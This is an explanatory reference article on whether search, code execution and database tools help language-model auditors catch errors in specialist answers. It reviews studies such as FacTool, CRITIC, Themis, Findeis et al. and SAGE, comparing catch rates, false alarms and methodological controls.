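# Do external tools help an AI auditor find errors in specialist answers?

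## What is an AI auditor, and what counts as helping it?

An AI auditor is a language model that checks whether an answer contains an error. The answer usually comes from another model or a person. Papers also call the auditor a judge, verifier, reviewer, critic or fact-checker. Developers rely on auditors because human checking is slow and expensive. They use the verdicts to compare models, filter training data and reward a model in training for good answers.

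A reader can catch a summary that contradicts its source by comparing the two. Specialist answers are harder to check because their correctness depends on specialist knowledge, records, rules or calculation. For example, a reader can't tell whether a drug dose is right from the wording alone.

A tool is anything outside the model that the auditor can call while it checks an answer, such as web search, document retrieval, a calculator, a program that runs code, a database or a rule checker. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor without tools as a passive judge, which must decide from the text it is given and what it learned in training. If neither contains a drug's current prescribing information, for example, a passive judge can't get it before giving a verdict, but an active judge can look it up. Whether tools help depends on whether an auditor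 catches more errors with them than the same auditor does without them (the no-tool baseline), and on how many correct answers it wrongly flags.

### One audit, step by step

*FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the early tool-using auditors, and one of its cases shows how the process works. While solving a word problem, ChatGPT multiplied 23 by 4,319,216 and got 99,305,768. The auditor first extracts each calculation in the solution as a separate claim. It then rewrites each claim as a line of Python that outputs "True" if the two sides match and "False" if they don't. A Python interpreter, which is the tool here, runs the line. For this multiplication the output is "False" (the product is 99,341,968), so the auditor marks the claim as wrong. FacTool passes a solution only if every calculation in it is correct, so the whole solution fails.

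The model checks other claims the same way, but more can go wrong. For a factual statement, it writes two search queries, Google returns snippets of text, and the model has to decide whether the snippets support the statement, though it could misread them.

Even the arithmetic check can miss a wrong answer if the calculations themselves are correct. In another problem from the same test, a shop charges $5 for a glass but only 60% of that for every second glass, and a customer wants 5,364,765 of them. ChatGPT priced every glass at $5. FacTool checked the calculations, found no errors in them, and accepted the solution.

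We can roughly count how often this happened from the percentages that Chern and colleagues report. They tested 100 solutions, 53 of them wrong. With GPT-4 as the auditor, the Python check caught all 38 faulty calculations, while GPT-4 on its own caught 25. But 20 of the 53 wrong solutions still passed because their errors were not in the calculations, which were all the tool checked. GPT-4 on its own let 30 pass. Tool output is decisive evidence if it is enough to settle whether the disputed point is right, and how much a tool helps an auditor depends heavily on how often it supplies such evidence.

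### Why an auditor without tools misses errors

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a judge with no answer key can grade an answer only against the one it would have given itself. Under that hypothesis, grading amounts to solving the question again, and a judge that can't solve it can only guess. The argument applies to questions with a single right answer and judges with no outside evidence, which fairly describes an auditor without tools checking a dose or a date from memory.

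Guessing often errs towards approval, which does more harm than erring evenly in both directions. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judge models in three languages, with and without a reference answer (a known correct answer). Without one, the judges tended to give wrong answers credit. Adding the reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though that is the extreme case and doesn't show how many changed in a typical setting. On a subset that people had also marked, the reversed verdicts generally matched the human ones. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports similar leniency on general prompts, where ratings bunch near the top of the scale because most answers look strong when a judge sees them alone.

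This tendency is not universal, though. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, gave three judges 4,530 answers about perovskite solar cells, a class of experimental solar cell. The researchers knew which answers were right because they had computed the true values from 45,441 device records. Given only the question and the answer, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, accepted 58% of the wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model, accepted only 11%, but it also rejected 31% of the correct ones. A strong auditor may err toward rejecting figures it can't verify.

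A reference answer is not a tool, and nobody has one in ordinary use, or there would be little need for an audit. Experiments that supply one are still useful here because they measure how much accuracy an auditor loses when it lacks information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives one judge the same 500 question-answer pairs under different conditions and reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of wrong answers caught and the share of correct answers passed. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with the source knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. The source knowledge is closer to what a good search might return, and it closed most of the gap between no help and the reference answer. Part of the reference answer's advantage came from simple matching, since a correct answer more or less repeats it.

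Ignorance of a fact is only one of the causes. Models also calculate unreliably, as the 13 faulty calculations that GPT-4 missed in the FacTool test suggest. An auditor may also share the mistakes of the model that wrote the answer, particularly if the two learned from similar text. The evidence for this last cause is indirect because it comes from agreement between judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 92 wrong verdicts by one judge on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Three other judges repeated the wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. It seems plausible that an auditor would similarly share the errors of the model it checks.

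A tool doesn't automatically settle which of the two models is right. To check a program, FacTool has the auditing model write three solutions, runs them all on some test inputs, and treats the majority output as correct. For one programming task, all three solutions failed on the input 0, so the output treated as correct was wrong even though the interpreter had run the code properly.

### Where the idea came from

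Tool-using auditors emerged in 2023. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, check it with a search engine or a code interpreter, and then rewrite it based on the results. They scored the rewritten answers, so their main results measure question answering with an audit step, rather than the audit alone. On a sample of 500 ambiguous general-knowledge questions, ChatGPT gave the expected answer to 62.0% when it could search and 55.2% when it had to write its own "evidence" under the same prompt. The code interpreter made much less difference on school mathematics, where the scores were 78.2% with it and 77.0% without it.

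FacTool, a couple of months later, tested error detection itself, using errors that ChatGPT had made without being asked to. It covered general knowledge, programs, mathematics and scientific citations. Tools made the most difference on citations. When GPT-4 judged from memory whether a cited paper existed with the stated authors and year, fewer than a quarter of the citations it passed were genuine. With a Google Scholar lookup, every citation it passed was genuine, but it also rejected 3 of the 33 real ones. On programs, the reported percentages imply that GPT-4 caught 20 of 53 faulty ones without tools and 41 with them, while false alarms rose from 4 to 6 among 111 correct programs.

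Researchers have also applied the idea to reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn from the scores. Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model called Themis to call seven tools, including a calculator, a calendar, a translator and Google search. Given a right and a wrong answer, Themis preferred the right one 93.3% of the time, against 75.6% for a comparable model without tools. The gain was very uneven, with the score rising from 34% to 91% on translation items but falling from 72% to 65% on the Google items. However, a table compiled by You and colleagues shows Themis scoring between 50% and 52% on three newer sets of answer pairs, where guessing would score 50%. Those sets cover chat, safety, reasoning and code, among other things, and probably few of their items require a tool like the calendar.

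You and colleagues also reviewed 34 tool-using judges by hand and recorded which kinds of tool each could call. They counted 60 uses in nine categories. Code execution accounts for 17 of the 60, and since a paper can count only once per category, half of the 34 judges run code. Search, over the web or a stored collection, is the other main category. The others include image tools, equation solvers and theorem provers, command lines, machine translation and software that operates a screen. The 34 are a selection from the literature, so the shares only roughly indicate current practice.

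### Counting catches and false alarms

Whether a tool "helps" depends on the measure. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the auditor flags as wrong. The false-alarm rate, which some papers call over-rejection, is the share of correct answers that it flags as wrong. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor checks 100 answers and 20 of them are wrong.

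| | Without tools | With tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers flagged (of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| Correct answers flagged (of 80) | 8 | 24 |
| All flags | 18 | 40 |
| Catch rate | 50% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 30% |
| Precision | 56% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 72% |

The auditor with tools finds six more errors but raises sixteen more false alarms, so its catch rate is much higher and its accuracy is lower. The tools are worth having if missing an error is worse than doing about three needless reviews. That is surely true in a pharmacy, but it may not be for a website's trivia answers.

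Qwen3-8B showed a similar pattern in the solar-cell test. When Han and colleagues gave it passages from the literature, its catch rate rose from 42% to 74%, and its false-alarm rate doubled from 22% to 45%. Accuracy still rose from 49% to 71%, but only because four in five of the answers in that test were wrong. With the same two rates, accuracy would fall from about 70% to 59% in a collection where four in five answers are right. Accuracy and precision therefore can't be compared between studies with different shares of wrong answers, and a study that reports only one of them omits information a user needs.

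Many papers instead report pairwise agreement, which is how often an auditor shown two answers picks the one labelled as better. If it picks the labelled answer in 70 of 100 pairs, its agreement is 70%, where random guessing would score 50%. The 93.3% for Themis is a pairwise agreement score. It doesn't translate into a catch rate, because an auditor comparing two answers is told that one is worse and an auditor checking a single answer isn't told whether it has an error.

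### When a tool raises the catch rate

A little bookkeeping shows what has to go right. The formula is this reference's own and comes from no published study:

catch rate = p·k + (1 − p)·c

Here p is the share of errors for which the tool returns decisive evidence, k is the share of those errors that the auditor then flags, and c is the auditor's catch rate on the rest. If the tool returns decisive evidence for 60% of the errors (p = 0.6), and the auditor flags 90% of those (k = 0.9) and 40% of the rest (c = 0.4), the overall catch rate is 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70.

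An empty search may lower c, because an auditor that takes it as confirmation will pass errors it would otherwise have doubted. If c falls to 0.2 for that reason, the catch rate drops to 0.62, which is still decent, but only because p is high. Suppose the same auditor catches 40% of errors without tools, and the tool settles only one error in ten. The catch rate with the tool is then 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, so the auditor would have done better without it.

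Low values of p are easy to find in specialist work. Claude Opus 5.5 caught 88.9% of the wrong solar-cell answers with nothing to consult and 91.1% with up to eight retrieved passages per question. Many of the questions asked for medians, counts or trends over a large body of papers, and eight passages are too few to determine a median over hundreds of devices. Database queries helped more. Some of the answers came from a model that had queried the device database, and when Han and colleagues also showed the judge those queries and their results, its catch rate on these answers rose from 53% to 74%. The judge could now see, for instance, that a query had computed a mean where the question asked for a median. The researchers supplied all of this material, so the test shows how much evidence helps a judge that already has it, but not whether an auditor would have found it.

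k can be well below 1 even when the auditor has the evidence it needs. FacTool with GPT-4 misjudged the claim that Jupiter is less dense than Saturn, although the search results were sufficient to refute it. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers swapped the reference answer for a different one. Judges often failed to grade by the new reference, but this failure nearly disappeared when the new reference matched what the judge had learned in training. An auditor with the same tendency will discount search results on points where its training left it wrong, which is where it most needs them.

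The formula leaves out false alarms and assumes that the tool is right. FacTool once rejected a correct division after checking it with Python, because the answer had been rounded to two decimal places.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

If an auditor catches 50% of errors without tools and 70% with them, the tools explain the difference only if everything else stayed the same: the model, the answers, the prompt apart from the tool itself, and the computing budget. Findeis et al. ran this kind of with-and-without comparison in 2025, but many published comparisons are less controlled. You et al. compared judges that use tools or other active checks with reasoning models that don't, and found "no uniform agentic advantage". Those judges are built on different models with different training, so the comparison can't show how much any one of them would lose without its tools.

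CRITIC has a better no-tool condition. Gou and colleagues kept the prompt, removed the search engine and had the model write the evidence itself, so both versions followed the same steps. Studies most easily overlook the number of attempts each version gets. In FacTool's program check, the version with tools also wrote three fresh solutions and several test inputs, while the baseline read the program and reasoned about it. The extra attempts may explain some of the increase from 20 to 41 caught programs. Testing this would require a baseline with the same number of attempts, which neither of the paper's two baselines had.

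A study also needs a rule for handling abstentions, because some auditors may answer that they can't tell or that the evidence is insufficient. An auditor that abstains on the hard half of a test will look accurate on the other half, so the study has to report how many answers received a verdict.

An error can be seeded, meaning that an experimenter put it into a correct answer on purpose, or natural, meaning that a model or person made it unprompted. Seeded errors are easy to count because the experimenter knows where each one is, but they include only the errors that somebody thought of planting. For many of the Themis items, GPT-4 wrote the wrong answer, with instructions to make it hard to tell from the right one. A model trained on thousands of such pairs may learn what GPT-4's planted errors look like. Natural errors are a harder and more relevant test, because whatever misled the writer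 may also mislead the auditor.

Their drawback is that somebody has to establish which answers are wrong. Han and colleagues could compute this, but most researchers rely on lists of reference answers, which have gaps. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports 26 answers that were incorrect according to a dataset's references but factually correct according to human annotators. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of about 0.3, while judges with retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. Scoring the judges against the dataset's labels would have penalized those with retrieved facts for correctly giving these answers higher scores.

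## Does the same auditor judge better with tools than without?

The broadest direct test is *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), by Findeis, Weers and colleagues at Cambridge and Apple. They added web search and code execution to four auditors that work without tools. Each auditor picked the better of two answers to the same request, so the results are pairwise agreement scores. Tools helped greatly on hard programming problems. On long factual answers, auditors with tools did much better than those with only a bare prompt, but barely better than those with a good prompt. An auditor without tools scored highest on a set of hard word problems.

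### How the audit runs

A model first reads each answer and fills in a short questionnaire on whether running code would help, whether the text involves arithmetic, whether it contains facts that a web search could check, and how confident the model is, from 0 to 5, that a search would help. The model's replies determine which of three tools run.

The fact checker adapts SAFE, an existing search procedure. It splits the answer into individual claims, searches the web for each one (up to three times by default) and marks each claim with a tick or a cross. The code checker uses OpenAI's code interpreter. The model writes its own tests for the program, runs them, and reports only whether the program is correct. The maths checker uses the same interpreter with different instructions, because a standard code tool performed badly on maths in early trials.

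In the last step, a model receives both answers with the tool results and picks one of the answers. If no tool fits either answer, the system returns the verdict of the no-tool baseline. If a tool fits only one answer, the system chooses at random, with equal odds, between the baseline's verdict and the verdict reached with tools.

Two of the four baselines use a bare prompt to select the better text, one with GPT-3.5-Turbo and one with GPT-4o. A third, ArenaHard, also runs on GPT-4o but with a much fuller prompt, under which the model writes its own answer before comparing the two. The fourth, AlpacaEval 2.0, runs on GPT-4-Turbo. These are the main results for which Findeis and colleagues give exact figures:

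| Answers | Pairs | No-tool baseline | Without tools | With tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long factual answers | 100 | GPT-4o, bare prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | 100 | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programs | 310 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, bare prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Hard programs | 310 | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH solutions | 483 | GPT-4o, bare prompt | 75% | 93% |
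| RewardMATH solutions | 483 | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 88% | 93% |

### Factual answers and the effect of a better prompt

For the factual test, a small OpenAI model wrote two answers to each of 100 questions, and the researchers planted one to three errors, such as a wrong name, number or date, in one answer of each pair. In a pair about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, the answer labelled worse gives the tower nine storeys and mentions sabotage as a possible cause of the tilt. The better answer gives it eight storeys and attributes the tilt to the soil.

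With the bare prompt, search raised GPT-4o's agreement with the labels from 63% to 81%. Three non-expert annotators did worse, agreeing with the labels on 77% of the pairs where they made a choice and calling 18% of the pairs ties.

But the ArenaHard prompt raised the same model from 63% to 78% without tools, which is 15 of the 18 points. The version with search scored two points higher than ArenaHard, a difference of two pairs out of 100, which is too few to distinguish from luck.

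The 81% and the 80% describe almost the same system. Findeis and colleagues reused the same runs of the tool steps for each baseline and changed only the fallback verdicts, which the system used for just 2.2% of factual answers. Whenever a tool ran, the system made its final choice with a separate short prompt that didn't include ArenaHard's instructions. The rise from 78% to 80% therefore shows the effect of replacing a good prompt with search. An auditor that combined this search procedure with ArenaHard's instructions might score higher than either, but the experiment didn't include one.

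The auditor's prompt is a serious alternative explanation for gains from tools in general. The prompt also mattered on the maths problems in RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs, where tools greatly improved the performance of auditors with simple prompts but barely changed that of ArenaHard.

### Maths

Each of the 483 problems in RewardMATH comes with a correct solution and nine wrong ones, of which the researchers picked one at random. The tool version beat the ArenaHard prompt by almost five points, making about 36 wrong choices instead of 58. That prompt again accounts for most of the gain over the bare prompt (12.5 of 17.3 points), but this time the tools also helped. The tool figures come from a single run, whereas the baselines are averages of five.

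On the word problems, by contrast, ArenaHard, which had no tools, beat every version that had them. The problems come from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, and the researchers kept the 116 that GPT-4o got wrong. Each pair consists of the reference solution and GPT-4o's wrong one. The versions with tools chose the reference solution in around 56% of pairs, or about 65. Guessing would get 58, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

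In one problem, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and earns $7.50 a year after costs, and the question is how many years it will take before the owner starts making money on it. Both solutions divide 90 by 7.5 and get 12. The wrong solution gives that as the answer, but the owner has only recovered his costs by then, so the correct answer is 13. An interpreter would confirm every calculation in both solutions, because the mistake comes from misreading the question, as with the half-priced glasses in the FacTool test.

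GPT-4o could catch such a mistake by running code only if it wrote a program that represented the question correctly, and it had already failed on every one of these problems. The researchers didn't select the RewardMATH problems this way, which is probably why code helped more there. Wrong labels account for less than two points of the poor result. Findeis and colleagues solved the problems by hand and found two incorrect reference solutions among the 116. On those two, the tool versions consistently preferred the correct answer and were marked wrong.

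### Programs, and a baseline worse than guessing

The 310 programming problems are from the competition level of APPS, a collection of coding problems with tests. Each pair contains a known correct solution and a GPT-4 solution that fails. The auditor doesn't get the tests and has to write its own, though a problem statement may include sample inputs and correct outputs to start from.

The prompt can't explain the gain here. GPT-4o scored 38% with ArenaHard's careful instructions and 72% with tools. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model, went from 31% to 71%.

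All four baselines, though, scored between 26% and 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the auditors must have systematically preferred the wrong programs. GPT-4 wrote every wrong program in this test, while the right ones were existing solutions from the collection. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the auditors may favour text that resembles their own output, a bias that other researchers have documented in model judges.

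So of the 34 points that separate ArenaHard from the tool version, 12 only bring the score up to the 50% expected from guessing, and 22 are above it. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 19 points are below that level and 21 above. If both programs in each pair had come from the same model, this bias would have mattered much less, and the baselines would probably have started near 50% or higher. The gain might then have been about 20 points, which is still large.

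Removing the bias is useful because auditors mostly check model-written answers. But it's a different benefit from finding bugs, and an auditor without the bias should gain less from tools than the table suggests.

### When no tool fits

Tools made the auditors worse at judging easy programs. Without tools, GPT-4-class auditors already agreed with the labels on more than 97% of the RewardBench coding pairs, so tools could correct at most five pairs in each set of 164. With tools, agreement fell by up to 9 percentage points, or roughly 15 pairs in 164. The researchers suspect that the code-running steps introduced noise. For instance, a badly written test can fail a correct program.

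They also tested the system on 1,554 RewardBench pairs about chat and safety, for which none of the tools was designed. The questionnaire mostly worked as intended, and the system fell back on the no-tool verdict for 73.9% of the pairs, compared with at most 2.2% on the factual, maths and programming sets. Agreement on the chat and safety pairs dropped by about 2 points at worst. Because a fallback verdict is the same as the baseline's, the whole loss must come from the remaining quarter of the pairs, where a 2-point overall loss amounts to nearly 8 points.

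Findeis and colleagues reviewed 30 of the failures from this set, in which the auditor had used a tool and made the wrong final choice in at least one run. In 9 of them the auditor had used the wrong tool. Sometimes the right choice was the answer that refused a dangerous request, but the auditor ran the fact checker and chose the more accurate answer. In 18 of the 30, including 6 of those 9, the auditor was wrong both with and without tools, so the tools can have caused at most 12 of the errors. The review covers only chat and safety questions, so it doesn't explain the failures on word problems or hard programs.

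### Tools without the procedure

All of these gains come from an auditor that had tools plus a questionnaire, separate instructions for each tool and a final step that combined the results. Findeis and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment, reported only in an appendix. They gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search through OpenAI's standard interface, without the other additions, and tested it with both the bare prompt and ArenaHard's. This experiment is arguably the most informative in the paper because it comes much closer to changing only the tools.

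With tools, the auditor did about as well as without them, or worse, on all four sets tested: factual answers, chat and safety, word problems, and hard programs. With the ArenaHard prompt, GPT-4o also stopped following the required output format in many cases, which left those cases without a usable verdict.

By contrast, the full procedure took GPT-4o from 38% to 72% on the programming pairs. Access to an interpreter wasn't enough to produce this gain. GPT-4o needed a procedure that made it run checks on nearly every pair and then showed it the results. During development, the researchers had also found that prototypes that left more decisions to the model were unreliable.

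These experiments lack a control that runs the full procedure without tools, where the model splits an answer into claims and checks each from memory, as in the no-tool condition of CRITIC. Without it, we can't say how much of the gain comes from the evidence and how much from going through an answer claim by claim. The procedure also used most of the computing budget, so the auditors with tools had more chances to notice an error.

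A procedure for using tools doesn't guarantee a gain either. VerifiAgent is an auditor that checks an answer for completeness and consistency, then picks a matching tool. You et al. ran it on Qwen3-8B and measured 68.9% on RewardBench. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen et al., 2025) reports 87.0% for the same model choosing between answers without tools. The two set-ups differ in more than the tools, so the gap is only a rough indication of the tools' effect. Findeis et al. also tried Themis, the reward model trained to call tools, on their own data. It scored between 48.0% and 49.5%, no better than guessing, though they say their set-up may be partly responsible. Themis's code tool needs ready-made tests, which their data lacked.

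### Newer models

GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o are old models by now, and no preprint from 2026 seems to repeat the comparison with current ones. The nearest later test is in the paper by Xu and colleagues, who ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, with and without a Python interpreter. They didn't include web search. They measured the model in two ways, once choosing between two answers and once scoring each answer separately, where the better answer should get the higher score. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts:

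| Test set | Choosing, no tool | Choosing, with tool | Scoring separately, no tool | Scoring separately, with tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPE Correctness (mixed questions with checkable answers) | 74.8 | 78.0 | 61.9 | 67.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 69.3 | 68.5 | 51.6 | 53.0 |
| CodeJudgeBench (programs) | 66.5 | 66.3 | 53.3 | 47.9 |
| RewardBench (chat, safety, reasoning) | 93.4 | 90.1 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
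| RM-Bench (chat, maths, code, safety) | 81.9 | 80.9 | 70.8 | 71.2 |
| JudgeBench (knowledge, reasoning, maths, code) | 75.4 | 74.6 | 66.9 | 66.5 |

When Gemini chose between two answers, the interpreter helped on one set, PPE Correctness, and slightly hurt on the other five. More than half of the gain came from a single part of PPE Correctness, where agreement rose from 75% to 84%. The questions in that part contain instructions that a program can check by counting, such as a minimum number of times a letter must appear. IFBench also tests whether answers follow instructions, but a program can't check many of its instructions, and the interpreter didn't help there. This fits the idea that a tool helps where its output is decisive evidence.

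Gemini gained nothing from the tool when judging programs, where Findeis and colleagues saw their largest gains. It scored 66.5% without the tool, well above chance, so there was no bias toward the wrong answer for the tool to correct. Other differences between the two tests could explain the lack of improvement equally well.

Qwen3-8B did worse with the interpreter than Gemini did. When Qwen3-8B chose between answers, the interpreter raised its score by 0.2 points on PPE Correctness but lowered it on the other five sets, by almost 9 points on IFBench. Xu and colleagues then trained small models to use the interpreter and got much better results.

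Current models may need less help to use tools well. *Can agents reliably design therapeutic antibodies?* (2026) had judge models with tools check antibody design work and compared their verdicts with those of fixed programs. Among judges that returned a verdict, agreement was nearly perfect for every model except GPT-5.6-luna. However, a program can settle these checks completely, and high agreement with tools doesn't show how much the tools contributed. A stronger model may well use its tools better and still gain less from them, because it makes fewer mistakes without them, as GPT-4-class auditors did on the easy programs.

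### Choosing an answer and flagging one

In ordinary use an auditor has only one answer to check. This is harder than choosing between two answers, partly because an auditor with two answers can look for errors where they disagree. If one text says the Leaning Tower has nine storeys and the other says eight, the auditor knows to check the number of storeys. If the auditor has only the first text, nothing singles out that number from dozens of other details.

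*Do Before You Judge* (2025) raises a similar objection, that pairwise tests measure how correct an answer is relative to the others, and its experiments have models judge answers one at a time instead. In the table above, Gemini without tools did between 8 and 18 points worse when it scored answers separately than when it compared them.

Coarse scores may explain part of that drop. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) looks at 3,662 pairs in which a judge gave both answers the same score although one was better. When asked to choose between them, the judge picked one in nearly every case, with 78.5% accuracy. So it could often tell the answers apart, but the difference was too small to show up in the scores. A yes-or-no verdict on whether an answer contains an error is even coarser than those scores.

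The effect of tools also changes inconsistently with the format. With separate scores, the interpreter helped Gemini on four of the six sets, including some where it had hurt before, but lowered its performance on programs by more than 5 points.

Pairwise agreement can also hide false alarms. The fact checker in the Cambridge and Apple system examines each answer separately and marks its claims, and the final step compares the two lists. Suppose the fact checker wrongly marks two claims as false in the correct answer and rightly marks four as false in the faulty one. An auditor that prefers the answer with fewer claims marked false still chooses correctly, and the pair counts as a success. But an auditor that sees only the correct answer, and flags any answer with a claim marked false, would raise a false alarm.

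## Does web search help an auditor catch false statements?

Most of the comparisons so far had an auditor choose between two answers, but researchers have also tested whether search helps an auditor judge if a single answer or statement is true. On most sets of short factual answers written by language models, search at least doubled the share of false answers the auditor caught. It also improved verdicts on political claims. It helped little or not at all where the auditor already did well from memory. Some of the improvement on political claims may come from finding a published fact-check of the same claim, which doesn't exist for most specialist answers.

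### How an auditor checks a claim by searching

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced SAFE, the procedure behind Findeis and colleagues' fact checker. In SAFE, a model rewrites each fact in a long answer so that it makes sense on its own, then searches Google for it.

Suppose an answer reads: "Metformin is a common first drug for type 2 diabetes. It is contraindicated when the patient's eGFR is below 45." (The eGFR is an estimate of kidney function from a blood test.) The second sentence is wrong because US labelling contraindicates the drug only below 30 and advises against starting it between 30 and 45. SAFE would extract two facts. The second begins with "It", which makes a poor search query, so the model rewrites it as "Metformin is contraindicated in patients with an eGFR below 45". If the search then finds the labelling, the model should mark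 the first fact as supported and the second as unsupported.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SAGE*, designed a procedure for short answers, with one verdict on the whole answer. The same researchers had described it a year earlier in a preprint, *TALE* (2025). Given the question "Below what eGFR is metformin contraindicated?" and the answer "45", SAGE might proceed like this (the search results are invented):

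1. The model writes a query from the question alone, such as "metformin contraindicated eGFR". It leaves out the answer so that the search doesn't assume 45 is right.
2. A search engine returns three snippets, and the model summarises them. The summary mentions both 30 and 45.
3. The model compares the summary with the answer and writes a short reflection, noting that two thresholds appear and that it's unclear which one is the contraindication.
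4. It uses the reflection to write a narrower query, such as "metformin label eGFR 30 contraindicated 45 starting treatment". The new results separate the two thresholds.
5. After three rounds, the model reads everything it has collected and returns "false" with an explanation.

SAGE can only judge an answer true or false. If the evidence is inconclusive, the judge is instructed to rely on its own knowledge when it is confident, and otherwise generally to reject the answer. SAGE can therefore reject a correct answer when the search misses a fact. In one test case, the answer correctly said that the actor Donnie Yen had won wushu tournaments several times. The search found nothing about those wins, and SAGE rejected the answer.

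### SAGE against the same judges without search

Badshah and colleagues used three models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both to write answers and to judge them. They took 300 questions from each of five public collections of general-knowledge questions. Three graduate researchers also marked all 1,800 answers for two of the collections, AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts).

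The main measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two sets of verdicts agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they agree completely. Search raised the judges' kappa with the human majority in all 18 combinations of judge, answering model and question set. The smallest increase was from 0.58 to 0.66 and the largest from 0.38 to 0.91.

Most of the improvement came from judges becoming less lenient. GPT-3.5 accepted 86% of its own HotpotQA answers without search and 50% with it. GPT-4 also accepted 50% of them when it had the reference answers.

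Catch rates follow from two sets of figures in the paper: how often each judge called an answer correct, and how often its verdict matched that of GPT-4 with the reference answers. For GPT-4o mini judging its own answers, they work out roughly as follows:

| Questions | Catch rate, no search | Catch rate, SAGE | False alarms, no search | False alarms, SAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous) | 38% | 77% | 11% | 13% |
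| HotpotQA (several facts) | 36% | 79% | 10% | 25% |
| FreshQA (recent events) | 30% | 69% | 6% | 11% |
| NQ-Open (real Google queries) | 26% | 58% | 2% | 12% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 40% | 48% | 3% | 4% |

Rounding in the published figures could shift these rates by a few points. GPT-4's labels are also imperfect. On GPT-4o mini's AmbigQA answers, SAGE's verdicts matched human verdicts better than GPT-4's did (0.91 against 0.70), so some of SAGE's apparent mistakes there must be errors in GPT-4's labels. On HotpotQA, GPT-4 was more reliable than SAGE.

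With search, the auditor caught more than twice the share of false statements on four of the five sets. It also wrongly flagged correct answers, most often on HotpotQA, where it flagged about a quarter of them. Search made little difference on TriviaQA. GPT-4o mini had answered 80% of those questions correctly, and when it judged the answers without search, it was already right 86% of the time.

### How much each part of the loop adds

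A full SAGE check makes ten model calls and three searches, so the judge gets far more attempts than one asked for a single verdict. Badshah and colleagues tested for this by having GPT-4o mini give ten verdicts without search and taking the majority. They also took a majority vote of three different models. These are the kappa scores against the human verdicts on GPT-4o mini's answers:

| Procedure | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
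| --- | --- | --- |
| One verdict, no search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Majority of ten verdicts, no search | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Majority of three models, no search | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One search, then a verdict | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One search with summary and reflection | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds (full SAGE) | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Extra attempts help, but ten verdicts without search gained only about a quarter as much as full SAGE on AmbigQA and a third as much on HotpotQA. A single search did better than ten verdicts but only slightly better than the three-model vote, so someone limited to one search per answer might do nearly as well by asking two other models instead. The summaries, reflections and further rounds account for about half of SAGE's total gain on AmbigQA and a little over a third on HotpotQA.

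The wording of the query matters too. When the researchers searched for the original question instead of having the model write queries, the judge's macro-F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.84 on AmbigQA and from 0.85 to 0.82 on HotpotQA. (Macro-F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of cases found, averaged so each possible verdict counts equally.) A fourth round of searching lowered performance by adding redundant and irrelevant material.

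The choice of search engine made a large difference. On AmbigQA, full SAGE scored 0.91 with Serper, which returns Google-style snippets, and 0.70 with Tavily. With a single Tavily search on HotpotQA, the judge scored 0.36, slightly below its score without search. Results from one search engine are therefore weak evidence about search in general.

Badshah and colleagues also examined 100 cases where SAGE disagreed with the human majority. In 23, the auditor misunderstood the question and searched for the wrong thing, and in 15 the search didn't return enough evidence. Most of the other errors arose after the auditor had found evidence.

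### Claims the auditor already judges well

The TriviaQA results suggest that search adds little where an auditor already does well. *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar contrast between political and encyclopedic claims. Its auditor checked statements rather than answers to questions. A main model without internet access wrote queries, and a second model searched the web and returned a summary. The main model could repeat this up to ten times before labeling the statement true or false.

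The political claims came from LIAR-New, a collection of statements checked by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The encyclopedic ones came from FEVER-v2, a set of deliberately difficult claims based on Wikipedia. The scores are macro-F1, as percentages:

| Auditor | Political, no search | Political, with search | Wikipedia, no search | Wikipedia, with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
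| GPT-3.5 | 59.3 | 64.7 | 75.9 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.9 | 71.7 | 84.7 | 84.6 |

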